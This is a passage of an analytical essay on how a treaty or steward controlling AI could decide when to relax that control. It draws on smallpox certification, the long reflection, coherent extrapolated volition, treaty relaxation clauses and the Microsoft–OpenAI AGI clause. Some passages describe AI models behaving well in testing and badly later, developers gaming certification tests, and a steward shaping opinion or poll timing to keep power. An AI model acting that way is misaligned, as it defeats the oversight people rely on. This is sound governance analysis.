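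A certifier would have reasons besides the quiet years for thinking the danger was gone, so suppose she begins 50 per cent confident that it is. She also thinks that if the danger remains, the chance of a disaster is 1 per cent a year. After 20 years without a disaster, she would be 55 per cent confident, and reaching 90 per cent would take about 219 years. If the yearly chance were 10 per cent, she would reach 90 per cent in 21 years. A long period without disaster is good evidence against large yearly risks, but the dangers people worry about with AI may be small in any one year and still intolerable.

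The actual situation is worse, because the risk isn't constant. Years when nobody could build a superintelligence are little evidence about years when many people can. And if the catastrophe would kill everyone, anyone alive to read the record will find no such catastrophe in it. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence, but it doesn't strengthen it.

The absence of disasters may also be due to the steward's own controls. If a strictly enforced halt lasted twenty years without a disaster, the reason could be that AI was no longer dangerous or that the halt was working. The record is evidence of the risk with the controls in place, but the certifier has to judge what would happen without them. For the same reason, Finke doubts that an absence of AI incidents would be enough to justify relaxing a treaty.

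Malaria officials checked whether the danger had passed by withdrawing controls and watching for the disease to return. Before the World Health Organization (WHO) registered an area as malaria-free, it required three consecutive years with no sign of transmission, the last two without general mosquito control. Officials could start spraying again if the disease came back. A steward could do something similar with restrictions whose failure would cause limited harm, but not with superintelligence if one failure might be fatal.

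Anyone who argues for ending control has to explain why the danger is gone, for example because nobody has the hardware or because a defence stops every known kind of attack. The certifier can then ask what could bring the danger back and whether anybody would notice.

### How the world certified the end of smallpox

On 8 May 1980, the 155 member states of WHO accepted that the world was free of smallpox and that there was no evidence it would return as an endemic disease. According to *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter of WHO's history of the campaign, the first conclusion rested on assessments of individual countries and the second on separate research into how the disease might come back.

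The record only had to be two years long. An expert group chose that period in 1967 without much discussion, and according to the history the choice was arbitrary, but it left a wide margin. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, health workers found outbreaks after they thought they had stopped transmission, but the longest delay was 34 weeks, well under the 104 weeks the rule required.

Two years could be enough because smallpox persists only by passing from person to person. It has no animal host, and people don't carry it for years without symptoms and then infect others. A hidden outbreak therefore has to keep making people sick, and it can't last long without many hundreds of cases. If competent searchers find none, that is strong evidence that the disease is gone.

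WHO put a lot of effort into checking the searches for smallpox cases. Assessment teams went back to random samples of the places that searchers had already visited. Other teams examined children for the facial scars that severe smallpox usually leaves. They included children old enough to have caught it when it was still common, so a team that found no scars had probably not looked properly. In India's national surveys of 1977, according to the review article *Smallpox*, examiners found scars on 38 of about 224,000 schoolchildren and on none of about 272,000 children below school age. In 1978 WHO also offered $1,000 to the first person who reported a confirmed case caught from another person, and nobody ever collected it.

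National health authorities compiled the evidence, and an international commission then visited to judge it. The commissioners couldn't examine a whole population in a few weeks, so they asked whether the country's surveillance would have detected smallpox if there had been any in the previous two years. They also chose for themselves which villages to visit. A commission could conclude either that it was satisfied or that it would be if the country took specific measures.

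WHO wanted outsiders to do this because people would suspect its own staff of having a stake in success. The first commission, in South America in 1973, was a poor start. The Brazilian government insisted that one of its senior health officials chair it, and the members examined the records rather superficially, though their conclusion turned out to be right. For Indonesia the next year, WHO recruited members from Australia and Malaysia, the countries with the most to lose if the disease was still there. Both members began as sceptics, and one had heard rumours of cases in Sumatra. WHO's staff welcomed this, since a sceptic's agreement would carry more weight with other governments.

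A Global Commission made the final judgement, certifying the worldwide eradication of smallpox in December 1979. Google Arts & Culture describes it as an independent panel of scientists from 19 nations. One member, Donald Henderson, had left WHO's smallpox unit less than three years earlier, and his successor there was still running the certification work. Henderson knew as much about the disease as anyone, but he was hardly a disinterested judge of whether the campaign had succeeded.

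The certifiers also lacked complete evidence. In Ethiopia, which had smallpox until 1976, surveillance workers reached 20,322 of 20,828 farmers' associations in six months. Their supervisors investigated 7,260 cases of fever with rash, and none was smallpox. But *The Completion of Global Certification*, another chapter of the history, records that war and resettlement kept teams from returning to the sites of the last outbreaks in 35 of the 99 districts that had recently had smallpox. The certifiers could accept those gaps because they understood how smallpox spread and had other ways to look for it, including searches from across the border.

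### What AI lacks

Smallpox had no silent carriers, but a dangerous AI model can exist without showing any sign of danger. A stolen copy can sit unused on a disk, and a model can behave well during testing and badly later. A laboratory could also tell smallpox from chickenpox with a sample from a patient's skin, but no comparable test separates dangerous AI from the rest.

The danger from AI also changes over time, whereas inspectors hunting smallpox in 1979 were looking for the same disease as in 1967. Finke notes that a fixed limit on computing power would not stop AI from improving, because developers would still find better data and algorithms. A project too small for inspectors to bother with this year might be dangerous at the same size in ten years.

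Perhaps the biggest difference is that people know how to build AI. Public health experts gave up on eradicating yellow fever after learning in the 1930s that animals carried the virus, since it could always return from the forest. Similarly, even if a steward destroyed every dangerous model, trained engineers could use published research to build another.

An AI certifier could still copy the way WHO tested its searchers. A treaty body might occasionally set up a prohibited training run in secret and see whether its inspectors found it. If they usually did, a year in which they found no other runs would be much stronger evidence that there were none. But it wouldn't show what would happen once such runs were legal.

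### The virus that two laboratories kept

The smallpox certifiers defined eradication as the end of illness caused by the virus, not the end of the virus itself. This made their job easier, because nobody could have checked every laboratory freezer in the world. The definition also excluded contained outbreaks imported from another country. In 1978, nearly a year after the last natural case, Birmingham had a smallpox outbreak linked to research on the virus at the city's university. The Global Commission treated this like an imported case, so the two-year waiting period didn't restart.

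WHO did try to reduce the stocks. It had identified at least 76 laboratories with the virus and aimed to have no more than four by 1980. Six still had it in May 1980, and two are known to have it now: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and Vektor in Novosibirsk, Russia. Biosafety experts convened by WHO inspect both every two years.

In 1996 WHO's member states resolved to destroy the remaining stocks of smallpox virus, and set a date in 1999. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* records that they postponed destruction until 2002 at the latest, then postponed it again without a firm date, and at later meetings kept putting off choosing one.

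Those who want the virus destroyed argue that an accident or a theft could release a disease to which most people now have no immunity. Laboratories can fail, as one did in Birmingham, and scientists have sequenced the virus, so they can do much of the research without live samples. Those who want to keep it, including the American and Russian governments, argue that researchers still need live virus to test drugs and vaccines. They also point out that other stocks may exist. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a government storeroom near Washington.

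Advances in making DNA have given both sides a new argument. In 2018 scientists reported that they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail. If people can rebuild smallpox too, researchers don't need to keep it for later use, but the world needs to be ready for somebody else to rebuild it.

Only some of the arguments for keeping the virus can expire. The need for it in research can end when the research is finished. But no inspection could rule out hidden vials, and making a virus will probably keep getting easier, so anyone who accepts these as reasons to keep the stocks today will still have them in 2080. When the members postponed destruction in 2002, they agreed to propose a new date once research results allowed a consensus on the timing. That is an achievement condition, but it doesn't list the experiments to be completed, and both custodians are among the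 members who have to reach the consensus.

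## "Reflection has concluded" as a condition

Once the danger is over and people have reached existential security, Toby Ord wants them to spend a long time working out what kind of future to aim for before they do anything they can't undo. A steward might keep some of its powers during this long reflection, to stop anyone from acting too soon. It would give them up when the reflection was over, so somebody would have to say when that was.

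### What the long reflection is for

In *The Precipice*, Ord aims for a final answer to the question of which future would be best. He hopes for the true answer, if moral questions have true answers, and otherwise for the one people would converge on through an ideal process of reflection. If even that is impossible, he would settle for the best compromise between the remaining views, which might involve giving different worldviews different galaxies.

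The case for waiting rests on past moral mistakes. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who was brilliant and cared deeply about ethics but still defended slavery. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay, adds that if people had settled the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and that people who settled them today might take factory farming.

The EA Forum's *Long reflection* collects estimates of how long this would take, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years. MacAskill has also spoken of 10,000 years, which he considers almost nothing for a civilisation that might last billions. But 10,000 years is about 400 generations, and if a steward stayed in charge throughout, only the last of them would see its control end. AI might make the wait much shorter. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, AI-assisted reflection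 could at some point achieve more in a few years than humans could in 1,000.

Ord wants ordinary life to continue in the meantime. He expects progress in most areas, and compares the period to the Renaissance. People would put off only major irreversible changes, such as settling other galaxies. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill also wants many cultures to survive, with fairly free migration between them and none powerful enough to conquer the rest. He presents the long reflection as an ideal, in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*.

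MacAskill has since proposed a more general goal in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is an intermediate stage at which society is heading for a near-best future, even if nobody can yet describe it. The long reflection is one version of this stage. He compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who don't know their destination but know they should climb to higher ground and look around. His provisional list of what a society needs includes material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, a wide range of futures still open, and debates in which better arguments win out over time.

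This suggests a different ending clause, under which the steward would hand over power once people are in a good position to reflect, without waiting for them to finish. A certifier could check parts of the list, such as whether people have enough to live on. Checking whether better arguments are winning is much harder, because the certifier would have to know which arguments are better. The list also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements, and a steward might offer to provide that stability itself, indefinitely.

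### Rules for stopping

Ord gives no test for when the reflection is over. The blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022), which quotes his main passages on the subject, asks how people could ever know that they had completed it.

Reflection might count as concluded when everyone agrees. But with 10 billion people, a one-in-a-million chance that any given person holds out would leave 10,000 holdouts, so the rule needs a threshold below 100 per cent. It also needs a way to tell real agreement from agreement under pressure. Secret ballots would protect people who hide their views for fear of losing their jobs, but they wouldn't reveal that a whole generation had heard only one side. Free migration would help a little, since people can leave a society whose official opinions they can't stand. *Reading List Preview* warns that the people doing the reflecting may decide that anyone who still disagrees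 just hasn't reflected enough, and could then reach any threshold by not counting the dissenters.

Another possible sign is that views have stopped changing. Ord has said that he wants a consensus people would still accept in a thousand years, rather than a truce that reflects who happens to hold power. But errors can be stable too. A certifier in ancient Greece could have watched for centuries as most people went on accepting slavery. MacAskill told the Dwarkesh Podcast that moral progress isn't a random walk, because good arguments affect what people believe, but he called them "a weak force". He also warns in *What We Owe the Future* that if the whole world converged on one set of values, there would be much less pressure for those values to change. Stability is therefore better evidence when rival views still have able defenders.

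It would also take a very long time to establish that a consensus will last. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard estimate for someone who knows nothing about a process except its record. After n years without a change, it gives a probability of (n + 1) / (n + m + 1) that the next m years will bring none either. Three hundred years of settled opinion would make another three hundred about as likely as not, but the probability of another million would be 0.03 per cent. The decisions Ord has in mind could last far longer than that, so a certifier would need some reason to trust the consensus besides its age.

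A vote would at least produce a result, but the same minority could lose every time. If the question is how to use the whole accessible universe, the losers can't live by their own values somewhere else. MacAskill once suggested dividing the accessible universe among people and letting them trade. By his rough count, each of 10 billion people would get about a thousand galaxies. That would satisfy people who mainly want to be left alone, but not those who object to what others plan to do in their galaxies, such as creating minds that suffer.

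Most of the people affected by such a vote would not have been born yet. Ord said in an interview with Andy Fitch that governments don't even try to represent future people, and he proposed ombudspersons for them, perhaps with seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords. But someone else would have to appoint the ombudspersons, and their constituents couldn't say whether they were doing a good job. A constitution could also require the same result in several votes, each thirty years after the last. Many people born after the first vote would take part in the later ones, although the final vote would still bind everyone born after it.

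A fixed term for reflection is easy to check, but whichever view was ahead on the last day would get to shape the future, so every faction would have a reason to save its money and its most effective propaganda for the final years. Nobody today can choose a sensible length either, if AI might do a thousand years' worth of thinking in a few.

The most practical rule is for the steward to release decisions one at a time. Ord says that people need not complete the reflection before moving forward, as long as they are confident enough about the broad shape of their aim before each bold and potentially irreversible step. People could then agree to settle Mars without agreeing on the purpose of civilisation. This rule works like a series of relaxation conditions, and the steward's power shrinks with every step.

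The order of the steps matters, however. If people first permit the mass production of digital minds and give them votes, those minds may decide every later question. And a minority overruled on one release loses only that decision, but ten releases that each look harmless may together settle the matter it cared about.

### When the steward shapes the answer

Whether reflection has concluded depends on what people think, and a steward that controls schools, news or AI advice can change what they think. This differs from alignment, where a steward can lie about whether the problem is solved but can't make AI systems safer by lying. To influence reflection, a steward could keep old disputes going so that people never agree, or it could lead them to agree sincerely that it should stay. In the second case, even an honest certifier with perfect evidence would have to report that the condition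 was met.

MacAskill suggested in 2018 that AI systems should do moral philosophy and offer people arguments, while people kept the final judgement. He thought it would be reckless to tell the systems to work out what was right and then do it. But whoever trains the advisers still has a lot of influence over the judgement. An adviser could give everyone the best arguments for one view and mediocre arguments for the others without telling a lie. *What We Owe the Future* proposes discouraging lying and brainwashing, especially by people in power, but such a rule would not cover a biased selection of true statements.

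A certifier could look for groups that the steward doesn't teach or advise. If communities with their own schools and separately built AI advisers come to the same view, the steward probably didn't produce it. If support for the steward is strong only among people who use its advisers, the certifier should be suspicious. The independent groups have to exist before anyone needs them, which is a good reason to protect MacAskill's variety of cultures from the beginning.

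The steward also gains from choosing when to poll. Suppose its preferred answer has a 5 per cent chance of winning any yearly poll, independently of the other years. If the steward can wait for a result it likes and then declare the reflection finished, its chance of getting that answer within twenty years is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Real opinion changes less freely from year to year, but a steward with influence over the news could help shift it. The steward should therefore have no control over the date of the decisive poll.

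Even a short period of control could lead to a longer one. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which leaders who entrench themselves for a short time can use that time to entrench themselves for longer. A steward with a fifty-year term would educate about two generations of the people who would later judge whether it should give up control.

### A first procedure that gives way

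In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should work out what people would conclude, so that nobody had to wait for them to do so. The AI would estimate what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. His simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in an important sense Fred wants box B. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed strongly enough, and it would need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it.

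The procedure is designed to end. Yudkowsky calls it an initial dynamic, and its purpose is to ask what people would want in its place. The answer might be a different AI, a legislature or a constitution. If people would want no such system, it shuts down. He also expected people's direct votes to take over gradually, as their actual decisions came closer to what they would want on reflection.

Yudkowsky also specified a default, which the long reflection lacks. In his proposal, the AI must not force people's wishes to agree, and if the result is that "humanity doesn't want anything coherent", the attempt should fail visibly and safely. A treaty could follow the same principle. If people have reached no shared answer by a set date, the steward's control would end and nobody could impose an answer.

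A human steward could not safely copy the rest. Yudkowsky warns that people are unreliable at guessing what others would want, and very tempted to interfere in their lives "for their own good". He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's deeper wishes. The same objection applies to a steward that stays in power on the grounds that its beneficiaries would want this if they were wiser.

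Somebody might need to check even an AI's result before it became irrevocable. Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and decide only whether to proceed or stop. The judge couldn't ask for improvements. He compares this to letting the programmers have an off switch but not a steering wheel.

He isn't sure that a judge is a good idea, because a better future might still horrify anyone alive today. He thinks most American abolitionists of 1800 would have been disgusted by the interracial marriages of 2000. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, imagines ancient Greeks appalled to find that the result contains no glorious deaths in combat. If they can change the result, they will, and the procedure will have been pointless. But if they refuse to look and the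 AI has a hidden flaw, it may destroy them. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the judge says no, so that the programmers learn nothing else.

A one-bit, yes-or-no verdict gives the judge little power only if nobody can keep asking for another. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three attempts, which he equates to 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future. By the same measure, a steward that could reject the outcome of humanity's reflection every year for a century, and accept the one it liked best, would have about 6.6 bits, enough in effect to steer the outcome.

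Yudkowsky's procedure still faces the problems of dissent and of people not yet born. Arbital proposes counting everyone now alive, because this is a simple rule that people could agree on. Animals, the dead or future people would be included if the living would want that on reflection. A commenter objects that there is an equally good case for counting future generations, or for giving more weight to people with more influence.

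Compromise can also go badly wrong, according to a correction on Arbital credited to Thomas Cederborg. Suppose people bargain over the future, a random person gets to decide everything if they fail to agree, and 1 per cent of them sincerely want to create a hell 100 times as bad as the others' heaven would be good. For the other 99 per cent, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would do better to give the 1 per cent the entire future in exchange for not building the hell. Anyone who relies on Ord's conciliation therefore has to decide carefully what happens if the talks fail.

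### Objections to waiting

Hanson thinks the long reflection would itself be a disaster. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), he argues that many small local choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and he thinks it would amount to "world government". People would get used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto that, and the regime might last forever.

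The best reply is that the steward doesn't have to prevent all irreversible change. It could enforce a few prohibitions, such as one on sending settlers to other star systems, and let fashions, languages and economies develop freely. This answers much of the charge of intrusiveness, but it gives up some of what the reflection was meant to protect, because people's values would keep drifting while they debated them. Hanson's point about the veto is harder to answer, and it counts strongly against any rule under which control continues until nearly everyone agrees to end it.

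According to an EA Forum summary, Felix Stocker and Hanson argue that people can't nearly eliminate existential risk without making large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space and the enhancement of human minds, which are the decisions they were supposed to save for the reflection. Ord accepts that security requires some lock-in, but replies that a few constraints can keep far more options open than they close. He would also make most of these constraints very difficult to overturn, like the provisions of a constitution, rather than permanent. This reply works well for rules that people can later repeal, but less well for a world government with a monopoly on superintelligence, which might not let anyone repeal anything.

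Other critics fear a great stagnation that would make people worse at thinking. In war and commerce, people suffer for misunderstanding the world, but a society devoted to debate might reward whichever ideas are most fun to believe or most useful for shaming opponents. Without growth, one group could get richer only at another's expense, so people would put their effort into arguing that they morally deserved more. Migration might not correct this, since MacAskill would consider limits on any one country's population, and a country at its limit couldn't accept newcomers however attractive it was. These critics would rather reflect while the economy grows and people spread through space.

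Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Ord's version, because he doesn't want to stop growth or technology. His version would still delay expansion into space, and the critics are right that this would eventually limit growth. But Ord notes that reaching other galaxies would take millions of years, so waiting a few more centuries would make little difference, and once the ships had left, nobody on Earth could easily call them back.

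## Writing a condition that others can check

A treaty could provide that control ends when AI is safe, which is what everyone cares about, but governments could argue for decades over whether that had happened. They could easily check whether a time limit had passed, but that wouldn't show that AI was safe.

A condition is accurate if it holds when, and only when, the danger has been dealt with. It is verifiable if all sides can tell whether it holds. Finke notes that verifiability requires both unambiguous wording and evidence that every signatory trusts. "Nobody ran a training run above the limit this year" is clear, but a government that suspects its rival of hiding a data centre won't accept the rival's word.

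Drafters usually make a condition easier to check by replacing what they care about with something they can measure. But a measure tends to stop being a good one once people have a reason to influence it, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Finke expects companies with money in frontier AI to work hard at satisfying any condition, whatever its purpose. Others might work equally hard to keep a treaty in force after AI had become safe.

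Suppose a certifier thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an alignment method works. She has a test that working methods pass 90 per cent of the time and faulty ones 10 per cent. A pass makes her 90 per cent confident, which is enough if ending control too early would be nine times as bad as an unnecessary wait. Then developers spend three years studying the test, and faulty methods start to pass 60 per cent of the time. A pass now makes her only 60 per cent confident (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)). Everyone can verify the pass as easily as before, and if the treaty makes a pass sufficient, control ends. She could prevent this by keeping the test secret, but then outsiders couldn't check her work.

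Even a simple numerical limit needs detailed rules about what counts towards it. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a cap of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 per second for running it. If the cap covered only a model's own training, a developer could get around it by training a huge model and using its output to train a small one, so Aguirre would count the huge model's training towards the small one's total. But he wouldn't count trial models that people discard, so a developer could train a hundred and keep the best. The count also stops wherever a person has made a "significant change" to the input, and inspectors and developers could disagree about what is significant.

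### Seven types of condition

Finke compares conditions for relaxing a limit on the computing power used in training. He assumes that NATO's members and China have signed, and that they can't switch off each other's data centres, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. He therefore adds two criteria to accuracy and verifiability. Preservation of sovereignty means a state keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind about AI. Precedent means earlier treaties have used such a condition successfully.

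| Type of condition in Finke | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal by one state after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
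| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the conditions for later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

The grades are his own judgements, and he contradicts himself once, in the text of the study, where he gives "no relaxation condition" a low grade for precedent.

He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war. Those governments accepted unprecedented international inspections, so he thinks frightened states will tolerate conditions that are intrusive, new or hard to check. He also assumes that the signatories expect large economic gains from AI. That makes accuracy more valuable, because they will want to relax the limit as soon as it is safe.

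Finke's ranking of the four criteria largely determines which condition looks best. He doesn't add up his grades, but if low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, a fixed time limit scores highest with 9 points, and no other condition gets more than 8. If the criteria instead have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in his order, progress in preparedness scores highest with 23 points, an absence of incidents gets 21, and the time limit gets 19.

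Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects. Finke calls determining how much is enough an open problem, so "medium" for verifiability looks generous. A "low" would cut its total to 21, the same as for the absence of incidents. But that condition's "high" for verifiability is generous too. One database he cites lists 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, and governments would have to agree on whether to blame those on AI or on the people using it. Anyone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident on purpose.

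He sketches several ways to make preparedness more definite. An expert council could certify solutions to a list of technical problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Researchers could be required to produce a capable model whose outputs they can explain completely in terms of concepts people understand. Or every government could submit a report on its plans for advanced AI. It is easy to check whether a government has submitted a report, but a government can write one without being prepared. Some might not even submit one. By September 2025, only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement on climate change had submitted the plans due that February.

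The council might also estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in the next 25 years. As Finke words this rule, the parties would end the agreement if the chance was substantially lower with it than without it, which is when the agreement is working. He presumably means the reverse, but the same slip in a treaty would be disastrous.

### What earlier treaties provide

Finke looked for precedents in agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer. None contains criteria that would void the whole treaty.

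States have been able to use loosely worded clauses to leave arms treaties, though other members have sometimes disputed the exit. START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, had a term of 15 years, but either side could withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States used a similar clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which President George W. Bush said was hindering defences against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many other members still don't recognise its withdrawal.

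The lack of precedent is less discouraging than it looks. The drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no point of completion to describe, because a state can always decide to build nuclear weapons. People who expect researchers to solve alignment have such a point in mind, even if they can't yet define it. Finke's survey also leaves out Intelsat, whose founders tied the review of their interim terms to the completion of a working satellite system.

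### Only dates, or never

If nobody can write a good achievement condition, a treaty could use dates instead. Nobody can fake a date, and governments are used to them. But when the date arrives, the parties still have to decide whether to renew, which means asking whether AI is safe without having agreed on how to tell. A date could also make the ending more dangerous. Finke adds that developers who expect a limit to lapse will spend its last years preparing to build as fast as they can, and that lobbyists will know exactly when to apply pressure.

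New START, the 2010 successor to START, had a ten-year term, which the parties extended by five years only days before it ended. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired, but its expiry is not evidence that the danger of nuclear war had fallen.

Another view is that people should never build some systems, in which case the treaty needs no ending. Finke cites Aguirre for this position, but Aguirre's argument supports a very demanding achievement condition more than a permanent ban. He wants to close the gates to AGI and superintelligence, but would let an international agency raise his cap if that were safe, "at say the level of provable safety guarantees". By a guarantee he means a number for the probability of a failure and a reason to believe that number. He argues for waiting because people who rush to build AGI may lose everything, when they could build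 it later and still enjoy nearly all the benefits.

A permanent ban would be simple to interpret, and no certifier could lift it by mistake. But the governments that signed it could still agree to end it, as they can with any treaty, and they would have no stated test for whether they should.

Finke also considers banning AI systems that have certain capabilities, such as copying themselves without help or carrying out serious cyberattacks. If such a ban covered only dangerous systems, it would never need relaxing. He doesn't rely on this approach because nobody knows how to specify capability levels that developers couldn't game.

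### Leaving the definition until later

Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates a new organisation. While the limit is in force, the organisation drafts the relaxation conditions, which must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. It then needs the parties to accept them. If the parties can't agree after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

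Finke takes the idea from the treaties protecting the ozone layer. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which mainly committed them to research, and two years later they agreed on binding restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. They could wait because the ozone layer was thinning slowly. AI is developing much faster, so Finke would impose the restrictions immediately and postpone only the rules for loosening them.

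There is a good case for this, because governments could start a halt without first settling what alignment means, and the drafters would have five years of evidence about how safety research fares under the limit. Requiring the parties' consent also keeps the organisation from imposing conditions that most of them consider too lax or too strict.

The proposal is weakest when the parties disagree. They must also agree to extend the agreement, so if they can't, the five-year term presumably runs out and the limit ends. NATO has 32 members, which makes 33 parties with China. If each has a 98 per cent chance of accepting the proposed conditions, independently of the others, the chance that all of them accept is 0.98^33, or about 51 per cent. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of signatories might be enough. That would help, but any government in that group that wanted to race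 could still end the limit by rejecting every proposal. Developers who expected this would also have the same reason to prepare that Finke warns fixed dates would give them.

If the limit continued by default instead, a government that was happy with it could use the same method to keep it going forever. Finke's choice makes sense for getting states to sign, since they know they can get out. But anyone who thinks a premature ending could kill everyone should want the limit to continue by default.

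He would also let a state withdraw after extraordinary events on four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. He includes this option only because a country outside the agreement might catch up.

Delay can also make agreement harder, even if it brings better evidence. People who draft a condition early don't know who will gain from it, which can make them more reasonable. Five years later, each government will know how many months ahead or behind it is, and will judge every proposed condition accordingly. A sensible compromise would be to settle the certifier, the standard of proof and the default at the start, and leave only the technical tests for later.

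### Microsoft, OpenAI and the arrival of AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI operated under a vague achievement condition for almost seven years. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. Willison (2026) traces the clause's wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but this definition doesn't specify how much work counts as "most" or who measures it.

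OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened. According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

In 2023 the companies added a profit threshold, which press reports revealed at the end of 2024. OpenAI would count as having AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this threshold as an addition to the charter's definition.

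The $100 billion profit test was a strange measure of intelligence, because a company might make that much from an excellent search engine, while an AI that could do every job might earn very little if rivals sold similar ones cheaply. The test matched Microsoft's financial interests fairly well. The Deep View, a newsletter, put Microsoft's share of those profits at $93 billion, so Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI's technology could pay it back.

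The test was also hard to check. An accountant can verify past profits, but this test concerned the "capability" to make them, which is a forecast. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. The Deep View reported that the declaration was still up to OpenAI's board, which could in principle have announced a $100 billion capability while the company was losing money. According to *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025), Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely because of one impressive model.

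In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI (OpenAI, 2025). This protected Microsoft from a premature declaration but not from a late one, because under the announced terms the panel had no role until OpenAI declared AGI. This gap mattered little here because OpenAI had a financial incentive to make the declaration. It was paying Microsoft roughly 20 per cent of its revenue, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, and the payments would stop once the panel agreed. But a steward that wanted to stay in power could prevent any review by not making a declaration.

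Outsiders had no way to judge the panel either. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that the companies hadn't disclosed its members, its criteria or the definition of AGI it would apply. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "not a super useful term", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had recently dismissed claiming an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

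By then much less depended on the answer, because the companies had started to replace the AGI condition with dates. They finished replacing it six months later.

| What Microsoft had | When it ended under the October 2025 terms | When it ends under the April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | After 2032, even if AGI came first | After 2032 |
| Exclusivity of that licence | At AGI | Immediately |
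| Share of OpenAI's revenue | When the panel verified AGI | After 2030, or when payments reach a cap |
| Rights to confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if that was sooner | Not mentioned in the announcement |

In late February 2026, a joint statement published by Microsoft confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. Only two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) took these words to mean that the clause no longer had any effect.

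A little over four months later, OpenAI released Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, considers powerful enough to count as AGI. "Welcome to the AGI era," he told reporters (Franzen, 2026, *Welcome to the AGI era*). When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that no contractual trigger depended on the term any more and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He also left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified, adding "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*).

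He could hardly have been so relaxed under the October 2025 terms. After a formal declaration, the panel would have had to decide whether AGI, which Brockman described as a "gray, fuzzy thing", had arrived. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive rights would have depended on that decision.

The clause's history suggests that vague terms cause little trouble while the result seems remote, but more as it approaches. In 2019 the companies could sign without agreeing on what AGI was. Later they tried a number and a panel, and in the end they preferred dates, which were unrelated to AGI but which both could check. The history also supports the worry about deferring a definition, because by the time the companies tried to improve theirs, each knew what it stood to lose.

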